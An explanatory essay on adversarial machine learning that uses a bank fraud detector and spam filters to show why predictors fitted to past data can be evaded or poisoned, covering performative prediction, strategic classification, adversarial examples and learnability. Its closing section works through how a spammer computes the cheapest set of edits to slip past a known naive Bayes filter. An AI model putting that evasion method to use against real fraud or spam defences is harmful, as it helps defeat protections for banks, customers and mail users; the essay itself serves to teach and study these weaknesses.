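# Why predictors fitted to past data can be exploited, and how adversaries hide records from a known model

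## Records, detectors and the two ways to defeat them

A detector is a computer program that decides which incoming cases to let through and which to stop. Email services run detectors against spam, banks against fraud and network operators against intruders. In most of them, a computer worked out the sorting rule from past cases whose true nature was later discovered. But the people a detector is meant to stop can study it and change what they send. Research on this problem is called adversarial classification or, more broadly, adversarial machine learning. In this literature, an adversary is anyone who gains when the detector errs and who can alter cases, with some effort or expense, to make it err.

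### Scores, thresholds and errors

A bank might use a detector to check each payment before the money leaves. The bank's data on one payment are a record, and each measured property of the payment is a feature, such as the amount, the hour, or whether the customer has used this device before. The detector turns the features into a single number, the score, and flags the payment if the score passes a fixed threshold.

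In a small invented example, a bank's detector adds 2 points to a payment's score for an unfamiliar device, 1.5 for a payee the customer added that day, 2 for an amount over £1,000, and 0.5 for a time between midnight and 5 a.m. The bank stops any payment that scores above 4. A £1,400 payment made at noon from an unfamiliar phone to a payee added that day scores 5.5. The record's gap is the 1.5 points by which its score exceeds the threshold.

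Now suppose the £1,400 came from an honest customer who has just bought a phone and is paying a builder. The bank has stopped a good payment, which is a false positive. If a thief sends £900 from an unfamiliar phone to a new payee, the payment scores only 3.5 and goes through, which is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 3 would stop the theft, but it would also stop every honest customer who buys a phone and pays somebody new on the same day.

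The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the harms are rarely equal. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett judged losing a legitimate email far worse than seeing an unwanted one, and for one calculation treated it as ten times as bad, but warned that researchers may not know how harmful each error really is. In *Tips for Adversarial Analytics*, David Skillicorn, a computer scientist who works on police and intelligence data, recommends ranking records by how normal they look and choosing the threshold only after seeing the ranking.

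The points themselves come from fitting. The bank has, say, a million past payments, each with a label, fraud or honest, that complaints and investigations later supplied. Fitting is a search through a family of candidate detectors for the one that makes the smallest errors on those records:

f̂ = the f that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the features of the i-th payment, yᵢ for its label and n for the number of payments. The loss ℓ sets how much each error counts, so a bank that especially wants to avoid false positives can count each one ten times. Statisticians call the procedure empirical risk minimisation. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, includes a second term that penalises complicated rules, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the sample.

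### What fitting assumes

A good result on last year's payments is worth something only if next year's payments resemble them. Learning theory makes this exact. Let D be the probability distribution from which payments and their labels come, r(f) the average loss of detector f over D, and f* the best detector in the family. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, give the standard guarantee:

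P( |r(f*) − r(f̂)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The fitted detector will very probably do almost as well as the best one available if there are enough past records and the search gets close to the true minimum. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, its average loss is within 0.01 of the best, except in the one sample out of twenty that is badly unrepresentative.

Every term in that inequality refers to D, so the guarantee no longer applies to the bank's payments if they come from another distribution once the detector is running. Holding back a tenth of the old records as a test doesn't help, because those also came from D. Barreno calls the broken assumption, that new payments will also come from D, the crux of the whole security problem.

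The assumption is that the distribution stays the same over time and does not depend on which detector the bank chose. Weather forecasting satisfies the second part because a forecast does not affect whether it rains. Fraud detection and spam filtering do not satisfy it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed in *Adversarial Classification* that essentially all data-mining algorithms nevertheless assumed the second part.

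### Drift and response

Records change for many reasons unrelated to detectors. Fawcett studied one archive of spam from 2002, which received about 146 messages a week, give or take 55. Fawcett's own saved mail came to about 12 messages a week, so spam made up between 67% and 99% of the combined weekly total. Word frequencies also changed. "Nigeria", "Lagos" and "beneficiary" surged together in one week in spring, when a wave of letters offered a share of a frozen bank account, and "Christmas" rose late in the year. In April 2003 sellers sent so much spam advertising packs of playing cards showing wanted Iraqis that the words of the advertisement briefly became good evidence of spam. Most of those words stopped being useful evidence when the campaign ended.

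This is ordinary drift. It violates the first half of the assumption but not the second, because the cards would have come and gone whatever filter people had installed.

Fawcett distinguished this from the changes spammers made in response to filters. Early filters looked for stock subject lines, and improved ones looked for telltale words in the body of the message. Spammers began to break up those words with stray punctuation or invisible formatting code. Some filters then removed the clutter and counted its presence as further evidence of spam, and spammers began padding messages with common English words to confuse filters that relied on word frequencies. The spammers would have made other changes if the filters had worked differently.

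A bank facing drift can refit its detector on recent records as often as is practical, and each new detector should work about as well as the last one did when it was new. But if adversaries are responding to the detector, each new one causes the next change. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods built to track drift allow the source of the data to change over time but not in response to the detector. They instead modeled the problem as a game between the two sides, and worked out both the easiest way to disguise a record and a detector that anticipates the disguise.

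Economists had met the same problem almost thirty years earlier. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation by steering the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of it that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the failures seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he proposed, half joking, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. He acknowledges in the entry that he based this on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Part of the decline would probably have happened even if nobody had reacted to the banks' policies, because the oil shock had disrupted economies in 1973 and 1974,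 and because the relationship that looks steadiest in a sample owes some of its steadiness to luck.

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave an argument that does not depend on those episodes. Economic models consist of equations fitted to what households and firms do, which they decide partly based on government policy. A change of policy therefore changes the equations, and a model fitted under the old policy cannot forecast the effects of the new one, however well it fitted before.

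In one of Lucas's examples, producers who see the price of their own goods rise cannot tell at once whether those goods have become more expensive relative to others or whether all prices are rising. They partly mistake a general rise for a relative one and produce more, so past data show output rising with inflation. An equation fitted to those data forecasts well until a government acts on it. If the government permanently raises inflation to increase output, producers come to expect the higher rate and the extra output disappears.

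Lucas also saw that drift and response occur together. Forecasters of the time kept having to adjust their fitted coefficients, which Lucas attributed partly to people adapting and partly to other causes, such as changing technology. His producers do not care whether the economist's model is right, whereas a fraudster profits from its mistakes and will look for them. Work on spam and fraud in the early 2000s addressed this harder case, and Skillicorn (2009), in *Adversarial Knowledge Discovery*, called for analysis to keep up with changes both in what is normal and in what adversaries do.

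### Evasion and poisoning

An adversary can attack a detector after it is fitted, by evasion, or before, by poisoning. Evasion means changing a record so that the finished detector lets it pass. The thief evades the toy detector by keeping a payment at £900, because the detector adds 2 points above £1,000. Poisoning means changing the data that will be used to fit a detector. The thief might open several accounts and spend months sending harmless payments from unfamiliar phones to new payees, so that the next fit gives that combination fewer points. Barreno calls evasion an exploratory attack and poisoning a causative attack. In the terms of the guarantee above, as Papernot and colleagues put it, evasion changes the distribution during use and poisoning changes it during fitting, so in both cases the two distributions no longer match.

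Skillicorn makes the same division by type of record. A disguised record contains some wrong values, such as an altered licence plate number. A planted record is deliberately odd, because analysts tend to select odd records for future training. One record can also serve both purposes. If a disguised fraud passes the detector and nobody reports it, it may enter next year's training data labelled "honest".

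Adversaries usually want a detector to let bad records through, but they may instead want it to stop good ones, which can make the detector useless or hurt a rival. Barreno separates these two aims. The four combinations below adapt Barreno's examples from network security to the bank.

| | The adversary wants bad records to pass | The adversary wants good records stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector is in use** | Evasion: a thief keeps each payment below £1,000 | A fraudster makes bad payments appear to come from an innocent shop, and the bank blocks the shop |
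| **The detector is still to be fitted** | Poisoning: harmless payments that resemble a planned fraud | Poisoning: planted frauds that resemble a rival shop's ordinary sales |

Barreno also distinguishes an adversary who cares about one particular record from one who will accept any success in a broad class. A thief with one stolen account needs that account's payment to go through, while a spammer sending a million messages does not mind which of them arrive.

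### What an adversary knows and can change

Knowledge of the model matters most for evasion. A thief who has the full model, meaning the table of points and the threshold, can work out which payments will pass without trying them. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both sides have full knowledge. They conceded that this is unlikely in practice but argued that each side can usually make a rough guess at what it does not know. Full knowledge is sometimes plausible. Papernot and colleagues point out that companies compress models and install them on smartphones, where a determined person may be able to reverse-engineer them.

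A less informed thief might know the features the bank looks at (device, payee and amount) but not how many points each one carries. With some payment data of their own, this thief can fit a surrogate model, which imitates the bank's detector, and practise on it. The least informed thief sees only the bank's verdicts, and learns by submitting test payments, or queries, and watching which ones go through. Security researchers call an attack white-box when the adversary has inside information about the model or its training data, and black-box when it has none. Knowing the features falls somewhere between knowing the full model and seeing only verdicts.

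The adversary's ability to change data is a separate matter. Someone using a stolen account picks the amount, the hour and the payee, but cannot easily give an unfamiliar phone a long history with the customer. Dalvi and colleagues model this by assigning a penalty to every change to every feature. Their adversary cannot change innocent people's records, and it leaves its own unchanged when the penalty for disguising them would exceed the value of success. For poisoning, the main limits are how much of the training data the adversary can supply and whether it also controls the labels. Barreno notes that a defender can sometimes safely assume the adversary does not control the labels.

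NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards agency's current classification, still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. For predictive systems, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, which try to extract the model or its training data. Privacy attacks are useful to a fraudster mainly as preparation for evasion.

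### Payment fraud in 2026

Almost all banks now use fitted detectors. In the survey behind PYMNTS's *Scams Get Personal* (2026), 96% of financial institutions had machine-learning and AI tools against fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking industry's trade body, credits the industry with stopping £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud (payments the account holder never agreed to) in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted.

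The frauds that banks fail to stop have become more numerous but smaller on average. Losses to unauthorised fraud fell 5% to £703.4 million while cases rose 11% to 3.81 million (UK Finance, 2026). The average loss was therefore about £185 a case, some 14% less than the year before. The consumer group Which? suggests that fraudsters may be choosing smaller payments to avoid triggering the banks' defences. A shift between categories of fraud cannot fully explain the drop, because the average also fell by around 9% within the largest category, online purchases with stolen card details. But banks blocking stolen cards sooner would produce the same figures, so the totals don't show whether fraudsters changed their behaviour.

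The other movement is towards persuading customers to send the money themselves. British losses to this kind of fraud rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. BioCatch attributes the rise to criminals targeting people instead of systems, though it sells tools against manipulation and has a commercial interest in that explanation. Some of the growth could have happened regardless of defences, as criminals found more victims on social media and online marketplaces. The European Banking Authority (2025), reporting jointly with the European Central Bank, found that strong customer authentication, the stricter identity checks that EU law requires for many payments, still works against the frauds it was designed for, while manipulation of payers is growing. Total payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Because fraud is staying down where the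 defence works and growing where it doesn't, it is more plausible that fraudsters are choosing their methods in response to defences.

The toy detector shows why such a payment is hard to stop. When a deceived customer sends £1,400 to a new payee at noon, they use their own phone, so the detector doesn't add the 2 points for an unfamiliar device. The score is 3.5, and the payment passes.

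## Why fitting a predictor to past data leaves it open to manipulation

Fitting to past payments finds the fraud detector that would have done best on those payments, but a bank needs one that does well on the payments fraudsters send in response to it.

### The missing term

Let θ be a detector's settings, such as the points and threshold of the toy example, and let Risk(θ, D) be its average loss over the distribution D. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) replaced the single distribution D with D(θ), the distribution of records that arrive once detector θ is in use. They called a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts.

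Suppose the bank collected its records while an older detector, φ, was running. Fitting then finds the θ that minimises

Risk(θ, D(φ))

whereas the bank wants the θ that minimises

Risk(θ, D(θ))

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field with nearly the same title, connect the two with an identity:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

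Fitting minimises the first term on the right and leaves out the bracket, which is the change in loss caused by people responding to θ. With enough past records, the bank can estimate the first term well for any detector it is considering. It can't estimate the bracket from those records, because they don't show how people would respond to a detector nobody has used yet.

Leaving out the bracketed term does no harm if it is zero or the same for every candidate detector, because the ranking of the candidates doesn't change. Fitting picks the wrong detector when the detectors that look best on past data also provoke the most damaging responses. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, states that settings that were optimal for the original data are most likely not optimal for the data that results from using them.

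To calculate the bracket, the bank needs a theory of how people respond. The usual theory is best response, in which a person with record x submits whichever record y maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Here f(y) is what the detector's verdict on y is worth to them, and c(x, y) is the disguise cost of turning x into y. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) builds a game on this assumption, in which a rule succeeds when its verdict on the altered record matches the truth about the original.

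### A cheap feature and a costly one

Suppose a bank has 1,000 past payments, 500 honest and 500 fraudulent, and knows two things about each. The sender filled in the reference field (feature A) in 95% of the honest payments and 5% of the frauds. The receiving account was more than two years old (feature B) in 80% of the honest payments and 20% of the frauds.

Getting a fraudulent payment through is worth 10 to the fraudster. Faking A costs 1, since it only takes some typing, and faking B costs 50. If the bank flags payments that lack A, a fraudster who fakes A gains 9. If the bank flags payments that lack B, a fraudster who faked B would lose 40, so no fraudster fakes it. As in Dalvi and colleagues' model, honest customers don't alter their records.

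| | Flag when A is absent | Flag when B is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payments flagged | 25 | 100 |
| Frauds passed, on past records | 25 | 100 |
| **Errors on past records** | **50** | **200** |
| Further frauds that pass after the response | 475 | 0 |
| **Errors after the response** | **525** | **200** |

Fitting to past data selects rule A, which makes 50 errors on that data, over rule B, which makes 200. Once adversaries respond, A's errors rise by 475 to 525, while B's stay at 200. A is then worse than having no detector, because passing every payment would make 500 errors.

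Letting the bank use both features at once doesn't help. Suppose A and B occur independently among honest payments, and also among frauds. Of the past payments with A but not B, 95 were honest and 20 fraudulent. Of those with B but not A, 20 were honest and 95 fraudulent. The bank would make the fewest errors on these records by using A alone.

The result depends on how many fraudsters respond. If only a share s of the 475 frauds without A acquire it, the A rule makes 50 + 475s errors, which is fewer than 200 as long as s is below about 32%. If faking A cost more than 10, no fraudster would do it, and fitting would have been right. The bank's choice therefore depends on how much disguise costs and how many people act on that cost, and the 1,000 records contain neither.

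### What fitting leaves out

The example shows one cause of the problem, which is that fitting weights a feature by how well it separated past records, regardless of how hard it is to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, describe a mismatch in incentives, because the people in the training records had no reason to alter their behaviour and the people in later records do. To measure how hard behaviour is to alter, they paid people in Kenya to change how they used their phones. Participants found it easier to change outgoing communications than incoming ones, and text messages than calls. An ordinary regression on old phone records can't use those differences, because the records don't contain them.

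People sometimes respond to a rule they only suspect exists. Governments in poor countries often use possessions to decide who gets benefits, since they can't observe income. Björkegren and colleagues cite a field study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, and people then underreported owning one by 16% on a follow-up survey.

Fitting also minimises average error, while an adversary looks for the worst case. Imagine a detector that wrongly passes every fraud for an amount between £612 and £615, a range that contained one past fraud in a thousand. Correcting the mistake would hardly lower the average loss, so fitting has little reason to do it. A fraudster who discovers the range can send every payment inside it. An objective that takes this into account replaces the loss on each record with the largest loss the adversary could cause by changing it:

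minimise over θ: Σ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ), where the maximum is over changes δ with c(δ) ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the record and ε is the limit on its cost. Vorobeychik (2023) argues in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that this problem and the best-response problem are essentially the same mathematically, and that researchers on each side mostly differ in the cost functions they assume. The two problems give the same error counts in the two-feature example. If only frauds can change, at a cost of at most 10, the worst case is again 525 errors for A and 200 for B.

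Hardt and colleagues rejected models in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, because a good student and a good college both gain from a correct admission. A rule designed for the worst case may guard against changes nobody would want to make. Vorobeychik replies that maximising error was only ever an approximation of what attackers want, and has worked well as one. The approximation seems close enough for a bank facing thieves, since a thief gains almost exactly when the bank errs.

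Past records also don't constrain a detector's verdict on kinds of payment the bank has never seen, such as those made through a new app or with an odd combination of amount and hour. Two detectors that agree on every past payment have the same number of past errors, even if they disagree on all other payments. The penalty for complicated rules that Barreno includes narrows the choice, but it favours the simpler detector, which isn't necessarily the safer one. Honest customers rarely send such payments, so the bank may not notice the gap until somebody looks for it.

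Finally, anyone with similar data can guess roughly what the bank's detector does, because the guarantee for fitting also applies to a fraudster's sample from the same source. In the two-feature example, a fraudster with 100 labelled payments would have a more than 99% chance of finding that A predicts better than B, if the two features err independently. Hardt and colleagues add that secrecy is not a robust solution because information about a rule can leak, and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions.

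### Proxies and causes

Hardt and colleagues open with a finding from education research that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could choose students by how many books their parents own, and the rule would predict well as long as parents didn't know about it. But books are cheap, so parents who heard of the rule could fill an attic with books nobody reads, and their child would learn nothing from them.

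The number of books is a proxy here. It is correlated with whatever helps the child, but buying more books doesn't provide that help, whereas changing a cause does change the outcome.

A bank or school often can't tell from past records whether a feature causes the outcome it predicts or only correlates with it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Skilled programmers may contribute more, or contributing may make people more skilled. Either could produce the same correlation, and so the same fitted rule. Applicants who start contributing to pass the screen raise their scores either way, but they become better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

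Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f causes as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before]

where Y is the quality the company cares about. The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive. Otherwise, in their terms, it encourages gaming.

A rule that rewards a proxy rather than a cause can still encourage improvement, if improving is part of the easiest way to raise the proxy. In their example, X is study, Y is knowledge and Z is a test score (the names are added here), with Y equal to X plus noise and Z equal to Y plus noise. The school rewards only Z, which has no effect on X or Y. A student can raise the score by cramming alone or by combining cramming with real study, and doing either makes the other easier. For one choice of numbers that fits their formula, raising the score by 1 takes 0.625 units of effort through cramming alone, but 0.5 if the student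 also raises study by 0.5. Students take the easier route, and their knowledge rises by 0.5.

Björkegren and colleagues also object to keeping only the features justified by theory, because this assumes that nobody can fake those features and that anyone can fake the rest effortlessly, whereas most behaviour can be faked with some effort or money.

A school might want to design a rule that makes students improve. Miller and colleagues prove that any method that always finds such a rule when one exists could also determine the direction of causation between every pair of directly linked variables. The proof assumes that wherever one variable causes another, some change to the first raises the second. These directions cannot in general be determined from observational data alone, so fitting a predictor to such data isn't enough, however many records there are. They can be determined by experiment,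 so the theorem doesn't rule out good incentives for anyone prepared to run experiments.

If people can truly improve, the bank or school has a third kind of error to consider. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) compares all three. Ordinary error compares the verdict on the original record with the original outcome. Strategic error compares the verdict on the altered record with the original outcome, and improvement-aware error compares that same verdict with the outcome after the change. With a single feature that makes success more likely, the best threshold is lowest for ordinary error, highest for strategic error and in between for improvement-aware error, though ties are possible. Raising the threshold rejects people who have only altered their features, but raising it too far also rejects some who have improved.

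Their model assumes that the old relationship between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features. Under that assumption, a child whose parents have just bought 400 books would do as well as one who grew up with 400. The assumption fails when the feature is a proxy. This problem rarely arises with fraud, because a payment from a stolen card is still theft after the thief fills in the reference field. The original outcome is therefore the right one to compare with.

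### Features that predict well and break easily

Work on images showed how readily fitting picks up features that an adversary can change. By the mid-2010s researchers knew that a change too small for a person to see could make an image-recognition network misclassify a photograph. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such misclassified images, called adversarial examples, arise from real patterns in the data, which fitting uses because they predict well. Many researchers had attributed adversarial examples to defects of the network or accidents of the training sample.

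Their definitions carry over to payments. Write y = 1 for an honest record and y = −1 for a fraudulent one, and scale each feature f to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if

E[ min over allowed changes δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

for some positive γ. A feature that meets the first condition and fails the second is useful but fragile. Code features A and B from the bank's example as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and allow frauds any change that costs less than 10. A's usefulness starts at 0.9 and falls to −0.05. B's starts at 0.6 and stays there. Ordinary fitting takes account only of the first number.

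To show that fragile features matter in practice, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the image very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, so a picture of a dog might carry the label "ship". A new network trained on this set got 63.3% right on normal, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

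A harder version assigned each class's pictures to one fixed wrong class, so everything a person could see in them pointed the new network towards the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. The tiny alterations must have contained information that helps to classify real photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues used the same idea to explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. They trained five types of network on the relabelled images, and the types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original network. Networks fitted to similar data come to rely on similar fragile features, so an attacker can develop an attack on one network and use it against another.

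Later work confirmed the central result but narrowed the range of attacks it explains. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. To find out how many attacks work through features of the data, they also trained four more networks for each network under attack, in the same way but from different random starting points. An altered image that also changes the classifications of those four is probably exploiting something in the data. If the four networks' outputs hardly change, the image is exploiting what Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug, a flaw specific to the attacked network.

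When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 3 levels out of 255, about 40% of the successful attacks barely affected the other networks. At 8 levels, this was true of only 0.2%. Small changes can thus exploit quirks of a single network, while larger ones mostly exploit features that every network learned from the data. A new network trained on images altered to exploit only such quirks, with random target labels, reached 11.3% accuracy, little better than guessing. These quirks are less useful than shared features to a fraudster without access to the bank's detector, because a copy the fraudster trains probably has different quirks.

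A remedy suggested by the original work also did less well in later tests. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from the features used by a network that resists small changes, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly resistant network. In Crawford and colleagues' version, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy against changes of 3 levels but only 2.0% at 8 levels, where a network trained directly on attacked images kept 61.6%. Ordinary training had again found fragile features in the filtered data. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) offer a likely reason in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*: some fragile features are entangled with robust ones, so it may be impossible to remove one kind and keep the other.

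In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether fragile features should count as features. These features are useful to networks that learn from labels, but they were of little use to several methods that learn from unlabelled images. Li and colleagues therefore regard them as shortcuts tied to one way of training. This weakens the claim that they are basic properties of images, but it does not reassure banks, which fit their detectors to labelled payments.

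*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival explanation. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons. They normally interfere with one another only slightly, but an attacker can push many unrelated features at once so that the interference adds up. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. Training on attacked images makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer features to represent and so less interference. In an artificial dataset where the researchers had chosen the fragile features in advance, the network dropped exactly those. Image networks probably suffer from both fragile features and interference, but shared neurons can't explain why the bank's two-feature rule fails, because the rule has no neurons.

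### When movement makes a rule impossible to learn

The bank in the example could have chosen B if it had known the disguise costs. But Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* that knowing how people can respond isn't always enough, even with plenty of data.

Their result uses the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. A family shatters a set of records if, for every way of marking each record "pass" or "flag", some rule in the family gives exactly those verdicts. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters, or infinite if the family shatters arbitrarily large sets.

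Take the rules "flag every payment above £t", one for each t. Such a rule can flag or pass any single payment, but no value of t flags a payment of £300 and passes one of £900. The family's VC dimension is therefore 1. A family is learnable, in the sense of the guarantee for fitting, exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. If some rule in the family makes no errors, the number of records a good learning method needs grows in proportion to

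(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the error the bank will tolerate and δ the chance of an unlucky sample. A dimension of 1 is about as easy as learning gets.

Now let people move. A person at x passes if any point within distance r of x passes, so each rule h becomes a new rule h′:

h′(x) = pass exactly when some x′ with |x − x′| ≤ r has h(x′) = pass

Filmus and colleagues construct a family of rules on the number line that has VC dimension 1, but whose moved versions have infinite VC dimension for every distance r above zero. A simplified version of their construction has one rule for each subset S of the numbers 1 to n. Each rule passes only the points i + s for each i in S, where s is a decimal that identifies S by having a 1 in the j-th decimal place if j is in S and a 0 otherwise. The four rules for n = 2 give the following results when people can move up to ⅓.

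| Subset S | Points that pass without moving | Person at 1⅓ | Person at 2⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | Flagged | Flagged |
| {1} | 1.1 | Passes | Flagged |
| {2} | 2.01 | Flagged | Passes |
| {1, 2} | 1.11 and 2.11 | Passes | Passes |

No point passes under two different rules. To shatter a pair of points, the family would need one rule that passes both and another that passes only the first, and those two rules would share a point. So the original dimension is 1. Once people can move, those at 1⅓ and 2⅓ can get every combination of verdicts, so the dimension is at least 2. The same pattern with n people shatters all n. For the full theorem, Filmus and colleagues place non-overlapping blocks of this kind along the line, one for every n and every range of distances.

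When people can move, the bank loses the information that the decimals gave it. Without movement, one passing record at 2.11 is enough to identify the rule, because no other rule passes that point. With movement, the bank learns from a pass at 2⅓ only that 2 belongs to the subset, and it needs separate evidence about every other number. Because n has no limit, no fixed number of records is enough to identify the rule.

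Few banks would consider rules like these, and Filmus and colleagues also give a condition that excludes them. The moved family is always learnable if formulas with a fixed number of real parameters, using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, can describe both the rules and the possible moves. Linear scores, decision trees of limited depth and neural networks of a fixed design with the usual activation functions all qualify, as do moves limited by most ordinary measures of distance. For k parameters, the number of records required grows roughly as k log(1/ε)/ε, plus terms that depend on the family and on δ. One of those terms is a constant that the general proof leaves unspecified, though narrower versions of the theorem give explicit bounds. Earlier work had covered particular cases, including linear rules with standard distance costs and, for families that are learnable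 to begin with, separable costs. Separable costs depend roughly on the difference in value between a person's final and starting positions.

The conditions rule out endlessly repeating patterns, such as moves that are possible whenever |sin(x′ − x)| is small. They must exclude these patterns because formulas that can pick out the whole numbers are enough to rebuild the counterexample. The theorem also covers only which points people can reach. It leaves open which of these points they choose and how their choices change the overall mix of records.

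A detector that adds up points for features easily meets the conditions for learnability, but this helps only a bank whose learning accounts for how people respond to the detector. Ordinary fitting still picks A for the two-feature bank, even though the bank has only a handful of rules to choose from, all easy to learn whether or not people change their features.

### When fitting works, and when responses help

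Fitting to past data avoids this problem where nobody responds to the detector. Perdomo and colleagues measure responsiveness by how far the distribution of records can shift for a given change in the detector's settings. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that if this sensitivity is zero, the term that ordinary fitting omits is also zero, so ordinary fitting is enough. People may fail to respond because they don't know about the rule, have nothing to gain from it, or, as with feature B, would lose more by changing their records than they would gain by passing.

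The missing term can also be negative, in which case people's responses make the detector more accurate. Björkegren and colleagues trace the idea to economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling. In its best-known form, employers can't see ability directly, but able people find education easier. If only able people think a degree is worth the effort, having one reveals ability, even if the courses taught them nothing useful.

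Suppose the bank has a third feature, C, which records whether the sender has confirmed their identity in person at a branch. Before any rule depends on it, 10% of honest senders and 5% of fraudsters have done so. Flagging payments without C would have made 475 errors on past records, 450 of them honest payments stopped, so fitting ranks C far behind A and B. But suppose the burden of the visit is 2 for an honest customer, in time and trouble, and 50 for a fraudster, because of the risk of arrest. Once the bank announces the rule, every honest customer makes the visit and no more fraudsters do. Only the 25 frauds whose senders had already confirmed their identity get through. If honest customers respond to every rule in this way, rules based on A, B and C make 500, 200 and 25 errors respectively, the reverse of their order on past data.

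A bank or school can also learn about causes from how people respond to its rules. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision-maker who doesn't know at first which features affect the outcome, but can find out by giving people reasons to change some of their features and observing what happens to the outcome. Each published rule is in effect an experiment, which supplies the kind of evidence that Miller and colleagues showed is missing from fitting. This only works if the decision-maker can tolerate some bad rules along the way and sees the true outcomes afterwards.

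Signalling can also fail, because it works only when the cost of a feature differs between the people the bank wants to let through and those it wants to stop. Björkegren and colleagues cite the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, who showed that the signal becomes muddled when costs vary for other reasons. Suppose two in five of the fraudsters without C could pay an accomplice 5 to pass the identity check for them. Another 190 frauds would get through, and C would make 215 errors, slightly more than B.

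## How the cheapest disguise is computed when the model is known

An adversary who has the full model still has to find the cheapest changes that get a record past it. Dalvi and colleagues solved this problem for naive Bayes, then the standard type of spam filter. Their method works for any detector that adds up points, including the bank's toy detector.

### A score made of log-odds

A naive Bayes filter compares how often each feature occurred in past spam and in past good mail. Suppose the word "syntax" appeared in 1% of the spam sent to a university department and 40% of the good mail. Finding the word in a new message makes the odds that it is spam 40 times lower. The filter multiplies together a ratio like this for every word it tracks, as though words occurred independently of one another within each kind of mail, which is the naive part. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication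 into a sum:

log [P(spam | x) / P(good | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(good)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | good)]

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the score, known as its log-odds. "Syntax" contributes log(0.01/0.40) = −3.7 when it is present and log(0.99/0.60) = +0.5 when it is absent. A spammer who adds the word therefore lowers the message's score by 4.2.

To set the threshold for their tests, Dalvi and colleagues gave the filter 1 point for each correct decision, subtracted 1 for each spam message it missed, and subtracted 10, 100 or 1,000 for each good message it stopped. With a penalty of 10, flagging a message gives a higher expected score when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, so the log-odds threshold is 1.7. A message with log-odds of 4.7 therefore has a gap of 3.0.

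### The cheapest set of changes

To get that message through, the spammer has to lower its score by at least 3.0. Each edit loses some sales because it makes the advertisement a little less persuasive. In this invented example, the spammer is considering four edits and measures the cost of each in pounds of lost sales per thousand messages.

| Edit | Score falls by | Cost | Fall per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
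| Remove the price | 2.0 | £3 | 0.67 |
| Replace "free" | 1.6 | £2 | 0.80 |
| Remove the capital letters | 1.4 | £2 | 0.70 |
| Add a greeting | 0.9 | £1 | 0.90 |

Making the edits that lower the score most per pound first, until the message passes, can cost more than necessary. Here the first two edits are adding a greeting and replacing "free", which together lower the score by 2.5 for £3. The score must fall by 3.0, so the next edit, removing the capitals, is also needed, which brings the total fall to 3.9 and the total cost to £5. Replacing "free" and removing the capitals without adding a greeting lowers the score by exactly 3.0 for £4, and no cheaper set is enough. Removing the price and adding a greeting also costs £4, but lowers the score by only 2.9, so the filter still stops the message.

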